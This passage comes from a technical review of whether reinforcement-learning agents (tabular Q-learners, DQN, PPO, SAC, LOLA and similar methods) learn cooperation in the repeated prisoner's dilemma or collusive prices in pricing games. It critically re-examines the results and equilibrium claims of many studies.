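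Their explanation begins like Bertrand and colleagues' theorem, except that the two learners have to switch to cooperation at about the same time. Why lose-shift lasts needs explaining, since a player could defect after DD and earn 50 instead of 48. The learner compares 48 plus the discounted value of being in CC with 50 plus the discounted value of being in DC. Against a lose-shift partner, CC and DC are worth the same, because both players defect next, which returns them to DD. So the learner keeps cooperating only if its estimate for DC is too low. At R = 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, an error of 2/0.95 ≈ 2.1 is enough. At R = 32, the error would have to be about 19. An estimate left over from a period of mutual defection, which is worth 500 at this discount factor, could easily be too low by either amount.

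Exploration corrects such errors by making learners reach DC more often. When Kasberger and colleagues kept the exploration rate at or above 5 percent, lose-shift became less common but did not disappear. Cooperation between separate learners can therefore still depend on outdated estimates, even though these learners receive the temptation payoff during training.

More exploration also made Pavlov more common overall, but not at R = 32. With that payoff and a discount factor of 0.95, 92 percent of the learners with extra exploration always defected. Pavlov is not an equilibrium in this case, although Kasberger and colleagues say it is. A player who defects against Pavlov gains 50 − 32 = 18 at once and loses at most 32 − 25 = 7 in the next round. Grim trigger is an equilibrium, so the learners could have sustained cooperation, but they were not wrong to reject Pavlov.

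In a robustness check closer to the third situation, Kasberger and colleagues put ten Q-learners in a group and gave each a new random partner after every repeated game. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. Lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. When the same two learners stayed together across games, the results resembled those of the main experiment, so restarting the game did not cause the change. Changing partners probably matters because two learners can no longer rely on having switched together. But the groups of ten also trained for longer, and the researchers do not rule out that this contributed.

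### Deep Q-networks that choose their partners

There is less evidence on separately trained deep learners. Son and colleagues found that DQN agents with many randomly assigned partners mostly ended in mutual defection. They also let each agent choose a partner from the other 31, using a separate soft actor-critic learner. The six settings varied whether agents saw a potential partner's last one, five or ten moves, and whether they also saw a code identifying that partner. Each setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

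| Moves visible | Mutual cooperation without identity | Mutual cooperation with identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant difference between history lengths | Below 0.3 |
| 5 or 10 | No significant difference between history lengths | Above 0.5 |

Partner choice thus allowed separately trained DQNs to cooperate even though any agent could meet any other. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators choosing each other and to defectors meeting agents that retaliated. Knowing a partner's identity undermined cooperation when agents had little other information. A defector could pick one victim and learn to exploit it, while a cooperator, chosen by many others, had to learn separately which of them to retaliate against. With longer histories, agents could respond to how a partner had behaved instead of who it was, and cooperation recovered.

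But longer histories also delayed cooperation. Without identity information, agents that saw only one move reached a high level of cooperation within about 50,000 rounds, compared with about 100,000 for those that saw five or ten. A longer history, unlike a single cooperative move, distinguishes unconditional cooperators from agents that will retaliate, so defectors could seek out the unconditional cooperators for a while.

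These results show that agents with separate networks can learn to cooperate, but they are weak evidence about whether two DQNs would find Pavlov. The agents lacked the information that Pavlov requires, and they could avoid defectors, which gave them an incentive to cooperate that a fixed pair doesn't have. A closer test would repeat Bertrand and colleagues' experiment with two networks instead of one. Separate random weights and replay samples could make the two DQNs switch at different times, like the two tables in the example above.

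### When partners come from different training runs

Two policies that each support cooperation can still fail to cooperate with each other. Suppose a Pavlov player from one training run meets a grim-trigger player from another. If the last round was CC, both cooperate. After any other outcome they soon reach DD, and from then on they alternate between a round in which only Pavlov cooperates and a round in which both defect. In the g = 1.8 game, the Pavlov player then averages 1.9 a round, less than the 2 it would get from mutual defection, and the grim-trigger player averages 2.9.

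Policies can clash in far more ways when there are 15 or 20 prices. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of tabular Q-learners in the logit pricing game with 20 prices and one-round memory. They did 250 runs at each of eight cost levels. Training took more than 2 million rounds on average, and the sellers ended with an average Δ between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level. The researchers then froze the policies and matched sellers from different runs. In the simplest test, the runs differed only in their random seed.

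Average profit fell to about the Nash level and stayed there however long the frozen sellers played. When the new rival also had a different cost, Δ was 72 percent lower on average than in training. The drop was largest when the costs were equal or nearly equal, which suggests that the main problem was the unfamiliar policy rather than the unfamiliar market.

Eschenbaum and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training partner. They froze pairs of policies and mapped where prices went from every possible combination of last prices. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but respond quite differently to the same price cut. Some pairs returned to the high price from any starting prices, while others had several resting points and reached the high one only from some starting prices. When they combined one seller from each of two such pairs, the mixed pair had several possible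 outcomes, none of which was the high price both sellers had charged in training.

When the sellers kept learning but did not explore, profits recovered to a fairly high level. Eschenbaum and colleagues consider the recovery too slow to be practical in a real market.

High prices carried over immediately when Eschenbaum and colleagues used a simpler design, in which each seller saw only its own last price. At the higher cost levels, sellers trained this way still charged high prices and earned almost the same profits with new partners as in training. Further learning then reduced their profits.

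Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion. A frozen seller that sees only its own last price follows the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does. This is why changing the rival doesn't affect its prices, but it also means the seller can't punish a rival for undercutting it. By Calvano and colleagues' definition, its high price is therefore not collusion. A rival that kept learning could take advantage of it, just as deep learners can learn to undercut a frozen tabular seller. Training against varied partners might reduce overfitting while keeping a seller's ability to respond.

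These tabular results are not enough to predict how a neural network would perform. A table's responses to rarely seen prices may be left over from early exploration and differ arbitrarily between runs. A network instead generalizes from nearby prices, which could make independently trained sellers more alike or spread the same mistake over many situations.

### Adapting to a new partner within months

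A firm could also start with a trained policy and adapt it in the market, a case between keeping the policy frozen and retraining it for a million rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) ask whether firms would choose starting policies and learning rates that lead to high prices. They ran 500 training games with tabular Q-learners and 15 prices, which gave them 1,000 policies. They sorted these by how well each had done with its training partner and how well it would do against a rival playing the best reply to it. Each choice combined a type of starting policy with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. They then had policies that had not trained together play each other for 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, and looked for equilibria among the choices.

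With equal costs of 1, two equilibria stood out. In one, both firms started with policies that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit, and let them adapt at the fastest rate. Their Δ reached about 0.70. In the other, firms randomised over several choices, and Δ reached about 0.50. Pairs that had trained together stayed above 0.80 with little or no adaptation. Luo and colleagues did not test deep reinforcement learners, but they also found at least one equilibrium with high prices for agents using an upper-confidence-bound rule, which favours prices whose profits are still uncertain, and for large language models given instructions and a price history.

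The result of 0.70 shows that recovery can be much faster than Eschenbaum and colleagues expected, at least with a high learning rate. The 0.50 is weaker evidence, since random pricing on a similar set of prices would score about the same. It is also unclear how much of the faster recovery came from cooperation learned in training. Before play, Luo and colleagues rescaled the Q-values to match a collusive outcome, which makes the values optimistic when a new partner is less accommodating. Pairs with random starting policies, the same optimistic scale and the same high learning rate reached about 0.65 without any training. Most of the trained policies could exploit these random ones, so training helped, but perhaps more with resisting exploitation than with raising prices.

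When firms could also choose a less optimistic scale, they chose it in equilibrium, and Δ was lower. Unequal costs had a stronger effect. With costs of 1 and 0.8, the lower-cost seller did best with a policy that had learned little collusion and hardly adapted, and high prices did not persist. Calvano and colleagues had found a Δ of about 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but their sellers used the same algorithm and settings and trained together from the start.

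## Policy-gradient learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Policy-gradient learners adjust the probabilities of their actions directly instead of comparing Q-values. Ordinary policy-gradient learners usually end up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when each policy is a small table of probabilities. Changing the learning rule can therefore prevent cooperation even without a neural network.

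### The gradient in a single round

Suppose a player in the g = 1.8 game cooperates with probability p and its partner independently cooperates with probability q. The player's expected payoff in one round is

3.6pq + 1.8p(1 − q) + 3.8(1 − p)q + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) = 2 + 1.8q − 0.2p.

Raising p lowers this payoff by 0.2 per unit, whatever q is, so the gradient always points toward defection. Programs usually compute p by passing an unbounded number through a logistic function, which multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p) and so changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

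Self-play might seem to reverse the sign. If one set of parameters controls both players, then p = q and the payoff becomes 2 + 1.6p, which rises with p. But an ordinary policy-gradient update doesn't follow that slope. It credits each copy's payoff only to that copy's own action and treats the partner's move as given. Averaging the updates of the two copies still gives −0.2. The sign changes only if the designer changes what the update counts:

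| What the update counts | Effect of raising the probability of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Own payoff, partner's move taken as given | −0.2 |
| Average payoff of both players, partner's move taken as given | +0.8 |
| Own payoff, both copies changing together | +1.6 |

The two copies also sample their actions independently. At p = 0.5, half of all rounds have one cooperator and one defector, so the temptation payoff enters the updates from the start. In Bertrand and colleagues' self-play without exploration, the copies always make the same move, so neither receives that payoff.

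A policy-gradient learner also lacks the optimistic value for an untried action that leads the Q-table out of always defect. The policy-gradient learner compares actions by what they have just earned. When the partner defects more often, the payoffs from both actions fall together, and the gap of 0.2 between them remains.

PPO stores a value estimate V for each situation, and V can start too high. An inflated V for the current situation lowers the advantage of both actions by the same amount, so on average it doesn't affect the choice between them. Optimism could still affect PPO through the γV(s′) term in the advantage, because an inflated V for a rarely visited situation could lead the learner to favor actions that reach it for a while.

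### Stable once reached, but hard to reach

With one-round memory, a player's move can affect what its partner does next. Against a partner that already plays Pavlov, cooperating after mutual cooperation gives a higher return than defecting if the discount factor γ exceeds 0.125, so the gradient raises the probability of cooperating in that situation. But if both players start by cooperating with probability 0.5 whatever happened in the previous round, neither responds to the other's moves, so the first updates lower the probability of cooperating after all four possible outcomes.

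How close to Pavlov do the players have to be? Suppose each follows Pavlov but makes the opposite move with probability ε, so that ε = 0 is Pavlov and ε = 0.5 is random play. Cooperating after CC then pays if

1.6γ(1 − 2ε)² > 0.2.

At γ = 0.6, this requires ε to be below about 0.27, so the players must already cooperate more than about 73 percent of the time after matching moves and less than about 27 percent of the time after different ones. If ε is between about 0.27 and 0.5 (random play), the gradient after CC pushes them away from Pavlov.

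Players who start at random can still become responsive as they learn. As both defect more, mutual defection (DD) becomes the most common situation, and the probability of cooperating there falls fastest. Each player is then somewhat more likely to cooperate if its partner has just cooperated. If cooperating raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by r, the player loses 0.2 now and gains about 1.8γr later. At γ = 0.6, the gain exceeds the loss only if r is above about 0.19. Whether r gets that large before cooperation dies out depends on the payoffs, the discount factor and the starting probabilities.

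Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that cooperation can last once learners are close to it. Their theorem applies to strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone lowers their own payoff. Gradient learners converge to the behaviour of such an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided they start close enough to it and take small enough steps. In the g = 1.8 game, Pavlov is a strict equilibrium when γ is above Pavlov's threshold, but always defect is one at any γ.

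The theorem has three limits here. It covers learners that put probabilities on whole policies, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave separate probabilities for each situation to later work. It guarantees that play matches the equilibrium, but the punishments may differ in situations that never arise, because those situations produce no gradient. They also leave open the size of the region around each equilibrium, which determines how often learners find cooperation from an arbitrary start. They prove a similar local result for Q-learning, so the two kinds of learner probably differ less in whether cooperation lasts than in how they reach it.

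### Ordinary learners defect even with exact gradients

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested pairs of ordinary policy-gradient learners, which they call naive learners. Each learner had a policy with one-round memory and followed the exact gradient of its own discounted payoff, treating its partner's policy as fixed. Over 50 runs, the pairs ended in mutual defection, averaging about −2 a round, whereas mutual cooperation would have given −1. Results were similar but noisier when the learners had to estimate the gradient from play.

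Because the gradients were exact, neither poor estimates nor a neural network can explain the defection. But the game was much less favorable to cooperation than the g = 1.8 game. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, compared with 0.2 and 1.8 in the g = 1.8 game. In the less favorable game, Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any γ below 1, and cooperation is worthwhile only if r exceeds one half. The result shows that policy gradients can fail to produce cooperation without a network, but not that they would fail in Bertrand and colleagues' game.

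Policy-gradient learners don't always fail to cooperate either. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) found that 8 of 100 runs with ordinary policy gradients and tabular policies reached cooperation (95 percent interval, 4 to 15 percent). One would expect this if cooperation is stable but few starting points lead to it.

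### Changing the learning rule

Foerster and colleagues' alternative, called LOLA, has each player account for how its policy will change its partner's next update. The player computes the payoff it would get after the partner takes one naive learning step, then adjusts its own policy to increase that payoff. Methods designed to influence a partner's learning in this way are called opponent shaping.

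Shaping requires memory. In a single round, the partner's gradient is −0.2 whatever the player does, so LOLA's extra term is zero. With memory, a player that becomes more likely to return cooperation raises its partner's payoff from cooperating. The partner then learns to cooperate more, which benefits the player. The extra term therefore rewards reciprocity, and in the experiments pairs of LOLA learners ended up playing tit-for-tat. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with exact gradients in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. LOLA pairs averaged −1.04 and naive pairs −1.98, close to the original −1.06 and −1.98.

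LOLA's success depends on extra information as well as a different learning rule. Exact LOLA uses the partner's policy parameters and payoffs, though Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that infers the partner's policy from its moves. Each LOLA learner also assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) notes that LOLA's extra term can also push learners away from outcomes that would be stable under ordinary learning.

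Shcherbinin and colleagues studied a related method, Meta-MAPG, which accounts for several future updates. It adds one term for the player's effect on its own later learning and another for its effect on its partner's later learning. Cooperation stayed at 8 percent with only the first term, rose to 32 percent with only the second, and reached 37 percent with both, which is not clearly different from 32. The improvement therefore came from influencing the partner's learning, although most runs still failed.

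The benefit did not carry over to neural networks. Shcherbinin and colleagues added the same terms to PPO, with a separate network for each agent and 25 runs per variant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents ended up defecting.

DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method, learns the update rule itself. After each match of 20 rounds, a trained network takes the player's own record of the match as input and outputs a change to the player's tendency to cooperate in each situation. Lee and colleagues trained this network to maximise a player's payoff over 100 matches, mainly against naive learners and copies of itself. They tested it with the textbook payoffs, running 128 tests of each pairing for every trained rule. Each test began with a random policy and lasted 50 matches.

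When DUOS played against a naive learner, the naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 percent. To check whether DUOS's final policy was enough to cause this, Lee and colleagues reran the tests with that policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in 14.1 percent of rounds. DUOS had got its partner to cooperate by changing its own policy over time, which a test of the final policy alone would have missed.

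Two DUOS learners cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds, and in 99.8 percent by the end. Rules from different training runs did about as well when paired. But when copies played each other during training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of their two payoffs. In the one-round g = 1.8 game, that changes the gradient from −0.2 to +0.8. This objective is sensible for a designer who expects the rule to play copies of itself, but it gives the copies a shared interest, so the self-play result is weak evidence that learners pursuing only their own payoffs would cooperate.

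Lee and colleagues also ran M-FOS, an older shaping method, and those results are better evidence on that point. They trained two separate M-FOS learners, each to maximize its own payoff, at first mostly against naive learners and then increasingly against each other. The pair averaged 2.99 per round, where full cooperation gives 3. But M-FOS has access to both players' policies, so this setup changes the learning rule, the partners and the available information all at once.

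DUOS learners cooperated with each other, but this didn't extend to most other methods. Their average payoff per round was 2.93 with each other, but between 1.28 and 2.58 with the seven opponents that were neither DUOS nor naive learners.

### Changing the partners

Training with more varied partners can lead to cooperation without a special learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that played half their games against another learning agent and half against a random tabular policy. Each tabular policy had five cooperation probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one for the first round and one for each of the four situations. Games lasted 100 rounds, and cooperating again lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2.

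Weis and colleagues tested two learning methods. One was A2C, an ordinary policy-gradient method with a learned value estimate. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), learns to predict how the game will continue and favours actions that lead to better predicted payoffs. The learning agents used recurrent networks, which can retain information from the whole game so far, and were not told which kind of partner they faced. Over ten runs, agents trained with either method came to cooperate with other learners.

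Two ablations, experiments that each remove one feature, ended in mutual defection:

- No tabular partners: the agents trained only against another learning agent.
- Known partners: at the start of each game, the agents received the tabular partner's policy, or a marker showing that the partner was another learner.

For A2C, removing the tabular partners leaves the learning rule and the network's memory unchanged. The difference in results therefore came from the varied partners, and a longer memory was not enough by itself. The comparison isolates the effect of partners less well for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the tabular games in its pretraining data with random moves.

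It is less obvious why random partners should help, since most of them don't reward cooperation. Against the pool as a whole, a player that always made the same move would do better by defecting. But a player that can tell partners apart does better still, because a few of them respond strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Weis and colleagues argue that this leads to cooperation in three steps, which they tested separately with PPI:

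1. Agents trained only against tabular partners learned to work out a partner's policy during the game and adjust to it.
2. The researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its willingness to adapt to draw out cooperation while keeping the larger share of the payoff.
3. Two such extorting agents then trained against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation, first within games and then through changes to the networks' weights.

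This account also explains the result with known partners. An agent that knows whom it faces doesn't need to work this out during play, so other learners have less opportunity to influence it. Having this information made cooperation less likely, much as knowing a partner's identity did for Son and colleagues' agents with short histories.

The evidence for the third step is weaker with A2C. In five runs, pairs of extorting A2C agents at first moved toward cooperation, but some later returned to defection. The steps show that agents could follow the proposed route, but not that agents in the mixed pool did. Early in mixed training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more, which fits the proposed route. They also mostly defected against tabular partners that did not reciprocate, so their cooperation was conditional.

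The idea that mutual extortion leads to cooperation comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), which trained learners in a pool that included naive ones. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method because no code had been released. Their version learned to exploit naive learners, as in the original, but did not reproduce the cooperation from mixed training. This failure may be due to a difference in implementation, and Weis and colleagues use a different method, but it is still a reason to replicate the 2026 result independently.

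### Reputation among changing partners

In a larger group, an exploited player may not meet the same partner again for some time. Reputation could help, because other players can respond to the defection. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of ten agents in a donation game, where a player who helps gives up less than the partner gains. The program paired agents at random in each of 50 rounds, so any two met about five times.

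Plain PPO agents ended up defecting even when helping lowered their own payoff by only 0.1 and raised their partner's by 0.5. Song and colleagues' method, COOPER, adds two modules to PPO. One combines the ratings that an agent's neighbours in a social network give to others, and the other updates the agent's rating of a partner after they play. Both learn from the game's payoffs alone. When helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.3 and a few agents in the network had many connections, COOPER agents cooperated an average of 72.6 percent of the time across six runs.

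Song and colleagues gave PPO the same raw observations, including reputations, and the same main settings, so the comparison is meant to vary how the learner processes information while keeping the information fixed. But if every agent is a plain PPO agent, none has a module for updating reputations, so it is unclear whether the reputations gave these agents any useful information. The result shows that PPO can fail in a fairly mild dilemma when partners keep changing, but it is weaker evidence about a fixed pair that can see each other's last moves.

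Removing COOPER's module for rating partners after play eliminated cooperation, while removing its module for neighbours' ratings reduced it. Cooperation also fell from 72.6 to 38 percent when all reputations started at their highest value instead of zero. In groups of 60, cooperation was 33.6 percent after the same number of training steps.

When everyone was connected to everyone else, agents tended to defect against partners they had last cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had last defected against, which doesn't look much like punishment. Song and colleagues argue that this policy is a Nash equilibrium, using an example with two players. Both cooperate at one meeting and defect at the next, each earning 0.2 and then 0. A player that defects at the first meeting and then returns to the policy earns 0.5 and then −0.3, so it gains nothing by deviating.

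But in this example, each player's rating of its partner depends only on the player's own last move, so nothing deters the partner from defecting. If the partner defected at every meeting, the pattern would not change, and the partner would earn 0.5 and 0 alternately instead of 0.2 and 0. The policy passes a test with one deviation but is not an equilibrium. COOPER does raise the cooperation rate well above PPO's.

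## Deep learners in pricing games

Deep learners in the repeated pricing game have ended up charging prices almost anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels. In the same logit market, two PPO sellers earned roughly the competitive profit in one study and more than 80 percent of the available collusive gain in another. Few of these studies report enough of their settings to explain such differences, and only some check whether punishment keeps prices high.

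### Tables and networks in the same markets

Deng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They paired two separate learners of the same type (two tables, two DQNs or two PPO agents) and gave each seller 15 prices. Both deep algorithms used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The sellers met in three markets: the logit market, the harsher one in which all buyers go to the cheaper seller, and a version of the harsher market in which neither seller can supply more than 0.6 units. Each combination had 20 runs. The approximate profit gains (Δ) over the last 10,000 periods were:

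| Market | Table | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cheaper seller takes all | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cheaper seller takes all, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

In the logit results, random pricing would score about 0.50, so the DQN and PPO sellers must have learned to undercut each other. The tabular sellers' 0.6 is only a little above random and well below the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found. Deng and colleagues ran no deviation test, so they don't show that the tabular sellers punished undercutting. Responding to the rival may have mattered, though, because prices fell close to the Nash level when a tabular seller could see only its own last price. Hiding the rival's prices made little difference to the deep learners.

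The other two rows are puzzling because the tabular learners scored less than random pricing would, which is about 0.62 in the second market and 0.56 in the third. Yet Deng and colleagues describe the tabular learners' prices as concentrated near the monopoly price, and two sellers who both charged that price would score 1. One possible explanation is that the plots divide each seller's profit by 0.25, the combined monopoly profit of both sellers, instead of 0.125, the monopoly profit of one. That would also explain why deep learners that undercut a tabular seller in these markets appear to score no more than about 1, although they should score almost 2 if they take nearly the whole market at a price just below 0.5. If this is right, the true values in these two rows are twice as large, and the DQNs did about as well as random pricing. The logit row is not affected.

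### Did the networks have enough time?

Deng and colleagues trained the tabular learners for 1,000,000 periods and the networks for 100,000. They chose these lengths based on when prices settled, reasoning that networks learn faster. But prices that settle at a low level can still rise later. In Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, both DQN and PPO sellers first settled on competitive prices and only later raised them together. Frick found the same sequence with soft actor-critic (SAC).

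A run of 100,000 periods may be short for DQN in particular. The DQN sellers in Banerjee's experiment trained for 1,000,000 periods, and under their exploration schedule they would still have chosen prices at random about 61 percent of the time at period 100,000. A seller gains nothing by cooperating with a rival that prices mostly at random. Deng and colleagues' DQNs may have explored much less by then, but running them for as long as the tabular Q-learners would have been a simple check.

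### The replay explanation

Deng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the algorithms use their data. Tabular Q-learning updates after each round, so it can quickly settle on a profitable price that both sellers keep charging. They argue that a DQN's experience replay breaks up these runs of similar rounds, which makes high prices harder to stabilise.

They did not test this by resizing or removing the memory, and other evidence suggests the opposite. PPO has no replay memory, yet it was the more competitive of the two networks in the logit market. Friedrich and colleagues found that giving DQN a larger memory led to more collusion. Frick's SAC sellers, which also use replay, tended to keep a learned punishment until identical rounds filled the whole memory. Old, varied rounds may therefore help a network retain its response to price cuts, because such cuts become rare once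 both sellers price high.

The contents of the replay memory may also matter. According to Banerjee's summary of a 2025 study by Han, sellers whose replay favoured certain rounds based on relative profit set high prices if they tolerated earning less than their rival, and prices near the Nash level if they did not. These findings don't explain why Deng and colleagues' DQNs competed, but they make replay alone an unlikely cause.

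### Undercutting a frozen table

Deng and colleagues also trained two tabular Q-learners together for 1,000,000 periods, froze one, and let a new DQN or PPO seller learn against it for 100,000 periods. In the logit market, the frozen Q-learner charged about 1.80 against the DQN and 1.75 against PPO, while both deep learners settled at about 1.60. When the deep learner charges 1.60 and the frozen Q-learner charges 1.80, they earn 0.363 and 0.218 a period. Their Δs are then 1.23 and −0.05, in line with the reported results.

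If the frozen tables had punished this undercutting effectively, it would have been unprofitable. Instead, they kept charging far more than a rival that undercut them round after round. Facing a deep learner is a harder test than a single forced price cut, because the deep learner could search for the most profitable strategy. But the tables were also facing an unfamiliar partner, and tabular sellers often fail to cooperate with partners from another training run. The result shows that these tables were easy to exploit when they couldn't adapt. It is weak evidence for Deng and colleagues' interpretation that deep learners are better at pricing in general, because they did not check whether a new table would also have learned to undercut.

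They also paired DQN with PPO and concluded that mixing algorithms makes collusion less likely, but the experiment's design makes this hard to conclude. The two algorithms learned in separate copies of the market, each against a copy of the other that the program replaced every 1,000 periods. In the market where PPO learned, PPO priced near the Nash level while the DQN's price rose toward the monopoly level, so PPO earned high profits and the DQN low ones. Two PPO sellers had scored about 0, so in this case adding a DQN raised prices.

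### Soft actor-critic with continuous prices

Frick tested SAC sellers that could choose any price within a range instead of picking from 15 prices. The sellers had separate networks and saw only the last pair of prices. After 50,000 periods, the mean Δ over 100 runs was about 0.3, with individual runs between 0.1 and 0.6. Tabular sellers take about a million periods, but even 50,000 hourly price changes would take almost six years.

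A Δ of 0.3 is lower than the score of uniform random pricing, which is 0.4 according to Frick and slightly more than 0.5 by the logit formula for this price range. Whether the sellers had learned to cooperate therefore depends on how they respond to undercutting. Frick tested this by forcing a seller to charge its best single-period reply to the rival's last price. The deviation was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases.

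The same test at earlier points in training gives a surprising comparison:

| Periods of training | Deviations that did not pay | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 35–49% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 26–39% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 23–36% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 24–38% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 30–43% |

The share was highest at 10,000 periods (41 percent), but this doesn't mean that punishment was more common then. Prices were still close to the Nash level, where a seller's best single-period reply is the price it is already charging, so the forced deviation changes almost nothing and small errors determine whether it is profitable. At higher prices, undercutting brings an immediate gain, so if it is unprofitable overall, the rival's response must have reduced the seller's later profits. The 36 percent is therefore better evidence of punishment than the 41 percent. The rise from 29 to 36 percent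 fits Frick's account that some sellers learned to punish late in training, but the intervals overlap.

Frick also stresses that profitable deviations usually gained only hundredths of a percent. This is weak evidence that play was close to equilibrium, because the measured gain would be small even without any punishment. If both sellers charge a price that gives Δ = 0.3, the best single-period undercut raises profit by about 0.9 percent in that period. Frick averages the gain over 100 periods, which reduces it to about 0.009 percent. The median measured gain was 0.003 percent and the upper quartile was 0.017 percent, so many sellers may have faced little or no punishment.

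The abstract reports the 36 percent as the share of simulations in which high prices are mutual best responses. But the test pools both sellers' deviations, and a pair is in equilibrium only if neither seller can gain by deviating. If only one seller could gain in some pairs, fewer than 36 percent of pairs would be in equilibrium.

In the runs that passed, prices dropped for one period after the deviation and then climbed back gradually, as each seller matched the other at slightly higher prices. Frick selected these runs because the deviation was unprofitable, so one would expect the response to hurt the deviating seller, and the details of that response are more informative. One representative pair of sellers could settle at either a high price or one near the Nash level. The pair returned to the high price after a small price cut but stayed near the Nash level after a large one.

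Testing a single forced price cut can still miss a more profitable deviation. In tabular pricing, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports that the apparent punishment deters only a deviation that no profit-maximising seller would choose. Frick's further checks reduce this concern but don't remove it. Of the deviations that were unprofitable when made once, 83 percent were also unprofitable when repeated for five periods, and on average no other single-period price did better than the one tested. Training a best reply to each frozen policy would settle whether a profitable deviation exists.

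Frick starts the critic's estimates at about 10 to encourage exploration. This probably did no harm, although optimistic starting values produced spurious high prices among memoryless tabular learners. Frick's variant of SAC doesn't discount, so the critic's target is the current profit minus average profit plus the next estimate. Adding 10 to every estimate also adds 10 to the target, so the error that drives learning doesn't change. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same start would add an error of −0.5 to each early update, which is larger in magnitude than one period's profit.

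Adding sellers weakened the result only moderately. With three sellers, the mean Δ was about 0.25 and the test detected punishment in 30 percent of cases. With four, a sizeable share of deviations became unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods.

### What theory says about actor-critic learners

Some theory supports the idea that learners like SAC can collude. Possnig (2023) proved that certain actor-critic algorithms, which work with a limited set of discrete states, converge to collusion. This kind of learning rule can therefore produce high prices without a deep network.

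The evidence on SAC sellers in this market is experimental because, as Frick explains, the proofs don't cover them. Possnig's learners maximise discounted profit, which Frick argues is not a well-defined objective when a network must approximate values over a continuous range of prices. The proofs also don't extend to networks with far more parameters than the problem needs, or to policies that keep choosing prices at random.

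### Why PPO gives opposite results

Frick reports in a footnote that PPO passed a Δ of 0.80 in about 5,000 periods in the same market, by charging high prices unconditionally instead of punishing price cuts. Deng and colleagues' PPO sellers had a Δ of about 0. Both studies used logit demand with the same parameters and price range, so the market can't explain the difference.

The way sellers represent prices might explain why Deng and colleagues' PPO results differ from Frick's. Deng and colleagues' PPO chooses among 15 discrete prices, and an untrained network gives each roughly the same probability. The seller therefore tries low prices from the start and learns how profitable they are. A continuous policy usually draws prices from a bell curve, and the network has to move the curve's centre. If Frick's PPO scales its output as the SAC sellers do, an untrained network centres its prices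 near the middle of the range, at about 1.70. Two sellers both charging 1.70 would already have a Δ of 0.71, and at 1.74 they would reach 0.80.

On this account, a small change in PPO's price was enough to make it look highly collusive, but this doesn't explain why the price rose. The best reply to a rival at 1.70 is about 1.57, so an accurate gradient would push the price down. Errors in the estimated advantages are one possible cause. Both sellers change their prices at once, so each may attribute a gain to its own price increase when the other's increase caused it.

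The length of training could matter as much. Schulman and colleagues used batches of 2,048 periods for their robotics tasks. At that length, 5,000 periods would contain only two full batches, while Deng and colleagues measured prices after 90,000 periods. A pair of sellers might price high at first and compete later, in which case the two results would show different stages of the same learning process. A seller can gain by undercutting a rival that prices high unconditionally, so such prices should be hard to sustain while PPO keeps exploring. Frick doesn't say how long the high prices lasted.

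PPO's settings may also be responsible. Friedrich and colleagues found that PPO became more competitive with a lower learning rate and more collusive when it made more passes over each batch. Filling its batches with rounds from several markets running in parallel, a common way to speed up training, could prevent collusion altogether. Deng and colleagues don't report PPO's learning rate, batch length, entropy bonus or discount factor. Frick's footnote gives no settings and cites the 2015 paper on trust region policy optimization, an earlier algorithm, as its source for PPO.

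Both papers attribute their results to the algorithm. Deng and colleagues argue that policy-gradient methods tend toward Nash equilibria and that clipping keeps PPO from settling on high prices. But clipping would also slow a seller's move away from high prices. Frick argues that on-policy algorithms generalise less well, which could explain the lack of punishment but not why prices ended up high rather than low. The competitive result fits better with findings from the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary policy-gradient learners usually defect.

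The two results differ on prices, but neither is evidence that PPO learned to cooperate, because the sellers competed in one and missed an easy chance to earn more in the other. Running one implementation with both kinds of price choice for 100,000 recorded periods would show whether the price representation or the stopping time matters more.

### DQNs that keep prices high

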